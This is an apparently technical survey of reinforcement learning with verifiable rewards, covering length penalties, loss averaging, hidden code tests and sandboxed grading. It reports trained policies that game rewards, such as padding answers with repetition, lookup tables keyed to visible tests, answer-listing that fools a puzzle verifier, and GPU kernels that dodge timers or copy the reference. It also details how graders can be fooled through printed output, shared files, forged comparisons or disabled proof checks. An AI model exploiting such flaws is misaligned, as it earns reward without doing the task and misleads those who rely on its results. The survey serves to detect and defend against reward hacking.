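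Lyu's advice to report how often the extractor finds an answer is worth following during training too, whether or not a project rewards format. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% after GRPO. The share of outputs in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the entire drop in accuracy. Of the roughly 35 outputs still in that format, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% of correctly formatted outputs before training. Most responses had grown to the 256-token limit, so many probably ended before the model stated an answer.

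## Length penalties and limits

Three parts of a recipe affect how long a model's outputs become. A hard token limit cuts off any output that reaches it. A length term raises or lowers the reward according to the number of tokens. The training loss averages over tokens, and some ways of averaging favour long wrong answers, so a recipe can put strong pressure on length even if its reward has no length term.

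### Hard token limits

Chen and colleagues apply no length penalty when training AceReason-Nemotron, but they cap responses at 8K tokens at first and later raise the cap to 16K, 24K and 32K. They did this to speed up training, and they found that starting directly at 16K or 24K gave worse results. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) widens its window from 2,048 to 24,576 tokens, partly to stop responses from growing too long. A cap can also limit a model's performance. Ettinger and colleagues credit most of the improvement in a later version of one Olmo model to two changes, one of which was raising the cap from 12K to 16K.

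Length caps cause false negatives, because sound reasoning that gets cut off receives the same reward as a wrong answer. *DAPO* (2025) describes this as reward noise. Its developers first masked truncated responses, leaving them out of the loss, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30 to 36. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also found that masking could stabilize training. In its final 32K stage, however, penalizing truncated responses worked better than masking them, by 1.2 to 2.9 points on four reported scores.

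Masking may also open a loophole, because a wrong answer that finishes gets a negative advantage, while one that hits the cap gets no update. The policy could learn to leave answers unfinished on problems it can't solve. A project could check for this by logging the share of truncated responses on hard problems.

### Length terms in the reward

DAPO's final recipe adds a soft penalty that starts before the cap. With an allowance of 16,384 tokens and a margin of 4,096, a response of L tokens receives:

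- 0 if L ≤ 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if 16,384 < L ≤ 20,480
- −1 if L > 20,480

An 18,432-token answer is halfway through the margin and has 0.5 subtracted from its reward. DAPO gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so this answer earns 0.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. A correct answer that uses the whole margin earns 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

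The penalty still favours shorter answers among wrong ones, so length alone could decide the advantages in a group with no correct answer, as format rewards can. DAPO avoids this by discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. It uses that filter for efficiency and stability, so the protection seems to be a side effect.

Adding the soft penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. The developers added their changes one after another, so the gain might have been different if they had added them in another order.

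Moonshot AI used a length term in Kimi k1.5 to curb responses that had grown excessively long. It compares each response with the others for the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives the length term λ. A wrong answer receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise. If the responses range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a 4,000-token answer receives 0.25 if correct and 0 if wrong, while a 10,000-token answer receives −0.5 whether it is correct or wrong. Moonshot trained without the length term at first because it could slow early learning, then added it.

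Under this rule, a wrong answer can't earn a bonus for being short, but it can avoid a penalty that way. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) removes that incentive by giving wrong answers a length reward of zero. *L1* (2025) instead uses a length reward to train a model to follow a token budget given in the prompt.

### A length reward that led to repetition

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, report that a length reward created a new exploit. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions from another reasoning model, then trained it with PPO on 7,500 competition problems. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the model's responses grew until many no longer fit in the 16K-token window, and training accuracy fell, at one point to nearly zero.

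To stabilize training, they introduced a reward based on both correctness and length:

R(L) = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πL / L_max))

Here r₀ is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward as the response approaches the limit, L_max. For correct answers the reward falls from +2 to +1, and for wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10. With a limit of 14,336 generated tokens, the formula gives these values:

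| Response length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.46 |

The formula was meant to make the model concise when it was right and keep it thinking when it was likely to be wrong. Response length and training accuracy became more stable, and benchmark scores improved. But the formula counts tokens regardless of their content. For any increase in length, a wrong answer gains ten times as much reward as a correct answer loses. Padding therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is below 10/11, or about 91%, as long as the response ends before the limit.

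With enough training, the policy began to exploit this by repeating itself to lengthen its responses on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, a word Yeo and colleagues had counted as a sign that it was trying another approach. Because the verifier could correctly mark every padded answer wrong, an audit of accepted answers would miss this exploit.

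Yeo and colleagues responded with a repetition penalty that subtracts 0.05 for each token in a 40-token sequence that has already appeared in the response. Under the formula, padding a wrong answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens gains about 7.1 points. If all the added text repeated earlier text, the penalty would total about 358 points before discounting.

Discounting determines how strongly a repetition penalty affects earlier tokens. With a discount factor of 0.99, a token 100 positions before the penalty receives 37% of it, so the penalty mostly affects tokens near the repeated text. Of two training runs with the same length reward, the one with the repetition penalty produced shorter responses and scored better on benchmarks.

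The length reward replaced responses that overran the window with responses that fit but were padded. The repetition penalty probably reduced the padding, since accuracy improved as the responses became shorter. However, it detects only exact copies, so a policy could still reword the same step several times without a penalty. The comparison also included only one run with the penalty and one without, so the improvement could be due to chance.

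Counting uses of "alternatively," would not reliably show whether real reasoning had returned. When Yeo and colleagues discounted the correctness reward as well as the repetition penalty, the model used the word more often because it abandoned promising approaches too quickly. With both discount factors at 0.99, it scored 47.9% on MATH-500, below its 50.4% before reinforcement learning. With an undiscounted correctness reward and a discount factor of 0.999 for repetition, it scored 58.0%.

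This makes rising length hard to interpret in other projects. *Gazal-R1* (2025) used the same kind of reward for medical reasoning and reported gradually longer responses. It takes the increase as a sign of more thorough exploration, but length alone doesn't show whether the responses were more thorough or padded.

A model can also add text after its answer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, compared two format rules. Under the rule that allowed text after the answer, length increased rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The other rule prevented that growth by requiring the model to emit its end-of-output marker right after the final tag. This requirement has no effect on padding within the reasoning.

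### How the loss can favour long wrong answers

Outputs can grow longer even when the reward depends only on correctness. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response before averaging across responses, whereas the usual policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the sum of the tokens' log-probability gradients. GRPO's averaging therefore has the same effect as dividing each response's advantage by its length.

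Dividing each answer's loss by its length in tokens weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token in a 5,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 500-token answer receives. Among correct answers, the division reinforces each token more strongly in shorter answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argued that it may explain part of the growth in response length that other projects interpret as better reasoning.

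Dr. GRPO, a correction to GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with each method, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the evaluation benchmarks, while maintaining accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the length correction.

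Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in all five open implementations of PPO they examined, including those from SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, although the PPO objective does not call for it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that their correction makes the gradient estimates more variable.

The bias can also favour short outputs. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trained a model to find objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, so averaging within each response pushed the model to report fewer objects. The same averaging should strengthen very short exploits. If a 10-token exploit and a 2,000-token solution have the same positive advantage, each token of the exploit gets 200 times the weight. This could matter for the short phrases that fool model judges, though it is an inference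 from the formula.

### Averaging over all tokens

DAPO uses a different correction, averaging the loss over all the tokens in a group so that each token has the same weight. Its developers found that overly long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO did not penalize enough. The change raised the AIME score only from 41 to 42, but they report that it made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier. Chen and colleagues use the same token-level loss, as do Olmo 3 and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which builds on AceReason-Nemotron.

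*DCPO* (2025) gives an example of how averaging over all tokens can wrongly give a longer response more influence despite its lower advantage. A 500-token response has an advantage of 1, and a 1,500-token response has an advantage of 0.5. Averaging over all 2,000 tokens gives them contributions of 0.25 and 0.375, respectively.

*Ring-Zero* attributes continued growth in length to this kind of loss. The model's responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that it already answered correctly on the first attempt. Verma also warns that averaging over all tokens gives long responses more weight. This warning is compatible with the argument for Dr. GRPO, because both averaging rules can favour length. Averaging within each response weakens the penalty for long wrong answers, while averaging over all tokens strengthens the push towards long correct ones.

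*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; a different Huang) describes a further problem with averaging over all tokens. In a group with two correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and six wrong answers of 3,000 tokens each, the advantages are +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The wrong answers together then contribute three times as much to the update as the correct ones. Averaging within each response would make the two contributions equal. Dr. GRPO's constant divisor produces the same three-to-one ratio because it also gives every token equal weight.

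Their method averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in that group. The table gives average accuracy across six benchmarks at the end of training.

| Model and training data | Within each response | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO data | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO data | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
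| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris data | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris data | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced method finished first in three of the four settings, but some margins are small enough that another seed might reverse them. The experiments measured accuracy and stability, so they don't show whether any of these rules makes exploits less common.

### What shorter reasoning costs

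Most length penalties aim to save tokens. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) presents them as a main way to make reasoning more efficient. One of its examples, Autothink, reduces the reward for longer correct answers and increases it for longer wrong ones. The reward that led to repetition in Yeo and colleagues' experiments did the same.

Earlier attempts to shorten reasoning often reduced accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the main cause was the training algorithm, not the penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a target of 4,000 tokens, using a simple rule that gives no reward to any response over a fixed limit. Early in training, nearly half of the problems provided no learning signal because all 16 responses to each earned zero.

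With ordinary GRPO, responses got shorter but accuracy kept falling. When Liu, Dong and colleagues normalized advantages across the whole batch, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. They then discarded problems whose responses all earned the same reward. Without this filter, responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, even though the model could have used twice as many.

They also relaxed clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Clipping had affected only about 1% of tokens, but these included many uses of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often introduce a change of approach. With all these changes, the model recovered its original accuracy and used over 70% fewer tokens. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* also reports much shorter responses with equal or better performance in four settings.

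These results show that a model can use far fewer tokens without losing benchmark accuracy. They are weaker evidence that it still checks its work or that a person can follow its reasoning. A model could skip a check that rarely changes the answer and lose almost no accuracy, and its compressed reasoning might be harder to audit. To test for both problems, a project could insert errors into partial solutions, compare how often the model detects them before and after training, and ask people whether they can follow the steps.

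### Why projects adopted these measures

| Measure | Main reason | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO's soft penalty | Reward noise and stability | Accuracy |
| Kimi k1.5's length reward | Excessively long responses | Response length and accuracy |
| Yeo and colleagues' length reward | Stability | Accuracy and length |
| Yeo and colleagues' repetition penalty | An exploit seen in training | Accuracy and length |
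| *Ring-Zero*'s end-marker rule | Text after the answer | Reward and length |
| Dr. GRPO's constant divisor | Bias in the loss | Accuracy and length of wrong answers |
| *DLER*'s truncation rule | Cost | Accuracy and length |

Only the repetition penalty and the end-marker rule were direct responses to padding. Liu, Dong and colleagues also suggest that truncation reduces reward hacking because it is simple. This is plausible because truncation can only remove reward and never rewards a wrong answer for its length. But they evaluated the rule by accuracy and length, so its effect on exploits is untested. The same is true of DAPO's penalty and the changes to loss averaging.

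## Hidden and enlarged test suites for code

The tests for a standalone programming problem cover only some of the possible inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. To prevent this, projects hide the tests, add more of them, reward only programs that pass every test, and drop problems with weak tests.

### How a wrong program passes

Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the prompt shows the three tests that decide the reward:

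- [3, 1, 2] should give 2
- [5, 9, 7] should give 7
- [10, 40, 20, 30] should give 30

A correct program removes duplicates, sorts the list and returns the second value from the end. A careless program does the same but forgets to remove duplicates. A third program computes nothing, and only looks up the three lists in a table of stored answers. All three programs pass. Five hidden tests separate them:

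| Hidden input | Correct output | Careless program | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| [8, 6] | 6 | 6 | No answer |
| [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | 4 | 4 | No answer |
| [4, 4, 1] | 1 | 4 | No answer |
| [7, 7, 3, 3] | 3 | 7 | No answer |
| [−2, −5, −2, −9] | −5 | −2 | No answer |

The careless program passes five of the eight tests, and the lookup table passes three. The lookup table is more dangerous during training because the same trick works on every problem whose tests appear in the prompt. Hiding the tests stops this trick, but the careless program fails only if a hidden test contains a duplicate of the largest value.

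Some recipes give partial credit, usually the share of tests passed. The lookup table would then earn 3/8, or 0.375, on the visible and hidden tests combined. If the other seven rollouts in its group earn nothing, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct program would get. An all-or-nothing reward gives all eight rollouts zero, so the group has no effect on the policy. But a nearly correct program also earns nothing, so the policy has less to learn from on hard problems.

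### How many tests are enough

A wrong program that fails on a fraction f of inputs has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of passing n randomly drawn tests. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes three tests 86% of the time but 105 tests only 0.5% of the time. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 105 tests about 99% of the time. Catching rare failures therefore requires tests aimed at edge cases, such as empty lists, repeated values and very large inputs.

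A larger test suite is also more likely to contain a bad test. If 1% of tests have the wrong expected output, 3% of three-test suites and 63% of 100-test suites contain at least one bad test. When a program must pass every test to earn any reward, one bad test causes every correct program to be rejected. Most recipes that enlarge a suite therefore also run a trusted solution against it.

### What open recipes did

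AceReason-Nemotron gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes every test within a time limit. Chen and colleagues selected tests covering edge cases and extreme inputs so that wrong programs would fail. They also dropped problems with several valid outputs, since comparing outputs would reject some correct programs. They had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem eight times and removed those it never solved. After all filtering, 8,520 problems remained.

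*Nemotron-Cascade* keeps the all-or-nothing rule and excludes problems whose tests cover too few edge cases, which leaves 9,800 problems. Running so many tests is slow. AceReason-Nemotron's verifier took about 552 seconds to check 1,024 programs, compared with 3.9 seconds for the same number of mathematics answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* reduced the time for a batch from 1,172 seconds to 416 seconds by calculating rewards asynchronously.

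DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model from Agentica and Together AI, uses a smaller set of tests. Luo, Tan and colleagues report that several popular datasets had flawed or missing tests, which produced misleading rewards and destabilised training. They kept only problems whose official solution passed every test, and trained on 24,000. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that each problem also needed at least five tests. A program earned the reward only if it passed the 15 tests with the longest inputs, each within 6 to 12 seconds, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Open, Compact Code Generator*. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that this all-or-nothing rule was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests.

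Input length is an imperfect measure of a test's difficulty. Long inputs expose slow programs, but when a problem has more than 15 tests, DeepCoder's rule drops the shortest inputs, which may include an empty list or a single element. Chen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed all of DeepCoder's selected tests but failed the official ones, though they do not say whether the length rule was responsible. Later projects that reuse the problems can have the same gaps. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, for example, describes a model trained on the same 24,000 problems.

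Liu and Zhang (2025) say in *Code-R1* that validated datasets and sandboxes are the likely reason their model clearly outperforms Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which was trained on more data but without filtering. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests because it is between two finished models, one of which started from a model specialised in mathematics.

Other projects generate tests with language models because human-written ones are scarce. *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each problem and write about 20 tests for it. Because many of these tests were wrong, it had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write a solution to each problem, then deleted every test that the solution failed. It also dropped problems with fewer than five tests left. This left 87,000 of the 124,000 problems, with about 16 tests each.

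The filter could also remove good tests. If Qwen's solution mishandled duplicates, it would fail a correct test that contains them, and the filter would delete that test. The remaining suite would then accept the same mistake from the policy. *rStar-Coder* generates the inputs first, then determines the expected outputs by mutual verification, which relies on agreement between solutions. This makes the dataset less dependent on any one solution, though solutions that share a mistake can still agree on a wrong output.

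AceCoder gave a reward of 1 for passing every test. After 80 steps, a 7-billion-parameter base model's score on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems, rose from 53.0% to 78.0%. Its average across all benchmarks reached 52.3%, compared with 49.1% for the same model trained on scores from a learned reward model. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the policy hacked the reward model, but they report no count of exploits. They tested their filter only when training reward models, so its effect on a policy rewarded directly by the tests is unknown.

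| Recipe | Tests used for the reward | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All, chosen to cover edge cases | False positives and false negatives |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | All, after dropping weakly tested problems | False positives and false negatives |
| DeepCoder | The 15 with the longest inputs | Memorised answers to public tests |
| AceCoder | All of about 16 generated tests | Too few problems with reliable tests |

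None of these recipes appears to include a comparison of hidden and visible tests, or of all-or-nothing and partial credit, on the same policy.

### A run that got worse with weak tests

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of weak test suites. They mixed in problems from sources such as DeepCoder's training set without their usual filtering, and accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly midway through training. They suspect that the policy had learned to ignore corner cases or to write brute-force solutions that were too slow for the stricter tests. Either habit would carry over to other problems.

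In a second run, they added problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution, and accuracy levelled off early. They suggest that the policy stopped using correct algorithms because the faulty tests rejected them. False negatives seem to have done more lasting harm here than in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

Both results support careful filtering, but they are weak evidence about exploits. Chen and colleagues do not report results from multiple seeds or inspect the rewarded programs. The added problems may also have differed from the originals in difficulty or topic, which could have contributed to the drop.

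### The leaky-suite experiment

A more careful experiment found almost no harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained small models on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with an average of 3.1 tests each. MBPP+, an extension, provides about 105 generated tests for each problem. One arm of the experiment rewarded programs that passed the original tests. The other used only the generated tests, which for most problems included none of the original ones.

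Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in both arms, using the same 250 problems, 400 steps and five seeds. Zhang then scored both on 292 held-out problems with the larger suites. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before collecting the data. The plan was to conclude that the original tests did no meaningful harm if the upper confidence bound on the loss in held-out score was below 1.5 percentage points.

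The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On the held-out problems, the model trained with them was 0.20 points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The extra reward therefore came from more lenient grading, and there was little sign of a difference in ability.

That bound is small in absolute terms, but training improved both arms by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain. The experiment rules out a large drop in accuracy, but it can't rule out that weak tests reduced the gain substantially.

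Zhang also audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the generated ones. About 48% were incorrect (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The others failed for reasons such as a generated test that rejected correct code or an input that the problem did not allow. The estimate fell from 69% as the audit identified more of these cases. Automatically comparing two test suites can therefore greatly overstate how much incorrect code earns a reward.

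The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Because these wrong programs did not become more common during training, they were false positives but not exploits.

Other evidence suggests that the policy was making ordinary mistakes. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models on 11 problems with persistent errors. On nine of them, the wrong programs that passed the original tests already gave the same characteristic wrong output at least as often as after training.

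In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the larger suite, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to false positives. Even so, false positives did not become more common.

The main measurements also held for two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. About 45% of DeepSeek's rewarded false positives and about 63% of Llama's were truly wrong. Zhang trained both models again for 800 steps with three seeds and found no growth in the share of groups where only false positives passed. This is good evidence of no growth for DeepSeek, but the Llama test had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

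A low-compute check before training predicted where the false positives would occur. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the generated ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with each problem's share of rewarded false positives during training. On problems the check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the false positives.

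These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and problems that take only a few lines of code. Replacing the weak tests with stronger ones made the reward more accurate. But the weak tests had not led to a growing exploit, so the experiment can't show whether stronger tests would have stopped one.

### Checking the same task under new names

A shortcut did spread in an experiment on logic puzzles. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A correct answer might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model could instead list the answers, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound". Both answers pass if the verifier checks only whether the output labels the given trains correctly. The list works like a lookup table in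 code, since the examples in the prompt are also the tests.

The stricter verifier renames the trains and cars but keeps their properties. If train 0 becomes t1 and still carries a red car, a rule about red cars still works, but a list that names train 0 no longer matches anything. The check needs no reference answer and accepts any correct rule, however the model words it.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the plain verifier and the other by the stricter one, and scored each copy's outputs with both verifiers. For the copy rewarded by the plain verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The plain score then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. For the copy rewarded by the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

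This is strong evidence that renaming removes this particular shortcut, because the second policy did not learn it even though the plain verifier would have accepted it. However, there was only one run of each kind. A shortcut that still works after renaming, such as a rule based on an irrelevant property that happens to fit the examples, would have passed both verifiers.

Tests of finished models are consistent with the training result. Across 1,000 puzzles, the original 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning, used 13. Some of OpenAI's models used far more. GPT-5-mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. There were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier puzzle levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR used none, but that classification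 is a presumption for OpenAI's models. The causal claim therefore rests on the two training runs.

### How often tests accept wrong patches

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how easily an attacker can find weak tests in software repository tasks, which are larger than standalone problems and require a patch to an existing project. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the problem, ran the tests, and compared the behavior of each passing patch with that of the correct one.

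*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites the first version of the audit as finding that 25% to 28.5% of tasks accept a wrong patch. The November 2026 revision lowers the main figure to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs. Fourteen tasks had seemed to accept wrong patches, but on three of them the only passing patches were the correct fix. In R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks accepted a wrong patch.

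These rates depend heavily on the attacker. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average on SWE-bench Verified rose to 57.8%. Both models received the start of the correct patch, which a policy would not have during training. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. Some patches that behave differently from the reference may also be valid. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the task description mentions, the rates for the two attackers with the start of the patch were 8.2% and 21.8%.

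An attacker told to cheat will find gaps that a policy might never use. Rajan therefore also examined 873 agent runs from a dataset used to fine-tune a coding model, all of which had passed their tests. In 19.4%, the patch gave a different result from the reference on a case that the task described. A language model reviewed these patches and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One patch checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a lookup table, much as in the earlier example. No person labelled these cases, but two further model reviews gave broadly similar results.

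Adding tests to close such gaps can create new errors. In a repair experiment by Rajan, 65 of 105 usable tests written by a language model (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. Rajan also asked a model judge whether new tests blocked the known exploits. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the code, 30 were wrong. A generated test should therefore pass on a trusted solution and fail on the exploit before it affects any reward.

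The audit shows that wrong patches can pass tests, but Rajan makes no claim about training. In the MBPP experiment, a policy earned rewards for wrong programs for hundreds of steps without producing more of them.

### Why weak tests matter more in some runs

The results probably differ because some shortcuts work on more tasks than others. Listing the trains works on every puzzle under the plain verifier, so the policy can apply what it learns from each success to the next puzzle. A bug that three MBPP tests miss usually helps on only one problem. Ignoring corner cases, which Chen and colleagues suspected in their run, falls in between.

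Whether the shortcut is easier than the solution also matters. Listing labels takes no more effort on a hard puzzle than on an easy one, but finding the rule does, which is consistent with shortcuts being concentrated in the harder levels. The wrong MBPP programs did not save comparable effort, because the policy still had to attempt the problem to produce them. Reinforcing these attempts may also strengthen skills that lead to correct programs. Similarly, a trigger in the arithmetic experiments did much less damage when it appeared alongside a real attempt to solve the problem.

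Training length seems to be only a partial explanation. The puzzle policy began using its shortcut at about step 250, while the main MBPP experiment ran for 400 steps, and training for 800 steps made no clear difference to the two models tested. However, steps are not equivalent across experiments, and the comparison between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 suggests that a shortcut can appear late.

The effect of model size is also unclear, because a stronger model may be better at finding shortcuts but needs them less often. The shortcut spread in a 7-billion-parameter model, and Chen and colleagues used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the smaller MBPP models may have been too weak to discover a reusable trick. Yet among OpenAI's models, the smallest relied on shortcuts most. GPT-5-nano used 368 across the 1,000 puzzles, while the full GPT-5 used 4.

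For a project with limited time, hiding the tests looks more urgent than adding more, because a model that can see the tests can exploit them in the same way on every problem. Researchers could measure the effect of hiding them directly by training two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with the grading tests in the prompt and one with them hidden, and scoring both with the same oracle.

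## Sandboxes for running submitted programs

Scoring a program against tests means running code that nobody has read. Projects usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited time, memory, files and network access. The sandbox is meant to protect the training machine from code that deletes files, uses up memory or contacts other computers. It is also meant to ensure that a program earns the reward only by returning correct answers. Projects often treat these two purposes as one, but a program that solved nothing can still earn the reward in a sandbox that keeps the machine safe.

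### Why a safe machine is not enough

The research group EleutherAI runs every submission to its testbed, djinn, in an isolated cloud sandbox. The testbed's verifiers contain deliberate flaws that let a program earn an undeserved reward, and the sandbox keeps the program from endangering any machine.

Such flaws often arise because the program and the grader share a process, which lets the program reach data and settings that the grader relies on. Projects that train models to write fast GPU programs, called kernels, have seen this during reinforcement learning. Their verifiers compare a kernel's output with that of a reference implementation and measure the speedup. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a policy that moved work to a part of the GPU that the timer did not monitor. In other cases, the policy postponed the computation until the correctness check, or reduced the task's parameters to leave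 less to compute.

In *Kevin* (2025), the policy's kernels could access the reference implementation, and the policy earned rewards by reusing it. The developers then gave no reward to kernels containing certain library names or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass". These text filters stop the known versions of the exploit, but they also reject legitimate code that contains the same words. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports attempts to change numerical settings for the whole process from within a kernel, and cites earlier work on kernels that exploit reference outputs left in GPU memory.

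A program that shares a file system with the grader may be able to read the expected outputs or rewrite the tests. If they share an output channel, the program can print the text the grader checks for. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* measured this with 100 wrong toy programs. A carelessly written verifier accepted 55 of them when printed text counted as an answer and 26 when only returned values counted. Adding hidden tests brought the number to zero. The study generated the programs itself, so these figures don't show how often a policy would write such programs.

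### A grading sequence that protects the verdict

Take the earlier problem of finding the second-largest distinct value in a list, with the hidden input [4, 4, 1] and the expected output 1. A sound grader could follow these steps:

1. Extract the code. The grader takes only the requested program from the response and ignores everything else. This prevents a submission from bringing its own test files or settings.
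2. Start a clean process. The program runs with no grading code loaded and nothing left over from earlier runs. This prevents it from altering the grader or leaving data for a later rollout.
3. Withhold the expected outputs. The process receives [4, 4, 1] but not the 1, and it has no access to a reference solution. This prevents the program from copying the answer.
4. Limit time, memory and network access. This prevents the program from stalling the grader or downloading a solution. A run that exceeds a limit must fail, because a grader that treated errors as passes would reward crashes.
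5. Return the value over a separate channel. A small wrapper calls the function and sends back its result, away from anything the program prints. This prevents printed text from counting as an answer or a verdict.
6. Compare outside the sandbox. The grader receives the result as plain data and checks it against its own copy of the test. This prevents the program from interfering with the comparison, for example by returning an object that controls how Python compares it.

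The fifth step is hard to do perfectly because the wrapper usually shares a process with the function it calls, so a program may still be able to send a forged result. But if the grader withholds the expected output and makes the comparison outside that process, a forged result must contain the right value to pass, so forging it gains the program little.

The sequence can't make up for weak tests, which accept the same wrong programs in any sandbox. A submission can also carry an exploit inside the file that the grader is supposed to accept. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem-proving task with an isolated verifier that rebuilt the project from the submitted source. A setting in that source turned off the check for whether a proof is valid, so an invalid proof received full reward.

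### What open recipes run

AceReason-Nemotron uses a local sandbox verifier that follows the code of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. In the first stage of code training, each step produced 1,024 programs (128 problems with 8 rollouts each). The verifier takes about 552 seconds to check that many programs, even with 64 parallel workers. Chen and colleagues trained on mathematics and code separately because mathematics answers are much faster to check.

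For Code-R1, Liu and Zhang tried code-execution servers, Docker containers and paid services before choosing firejail, a Linux tool that restricts what a process can do. They wanted a sandbox that was reliable, fast and secure, and worried that the university's IT staff would shut down the server if it was insecure. Docker was generally reliable but handled only about 20 samples per second on 192 processor cores.

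Open-R1 sends submitted programs to cloud sandboxes from the company E2B. E2B's published reward code puts each program and its test cases in the same evaluation script, then runs the script in the sandbox. This keeps the program off the training machine, but the program may still be able to access the expected outputs, depending on how the script separates the two.

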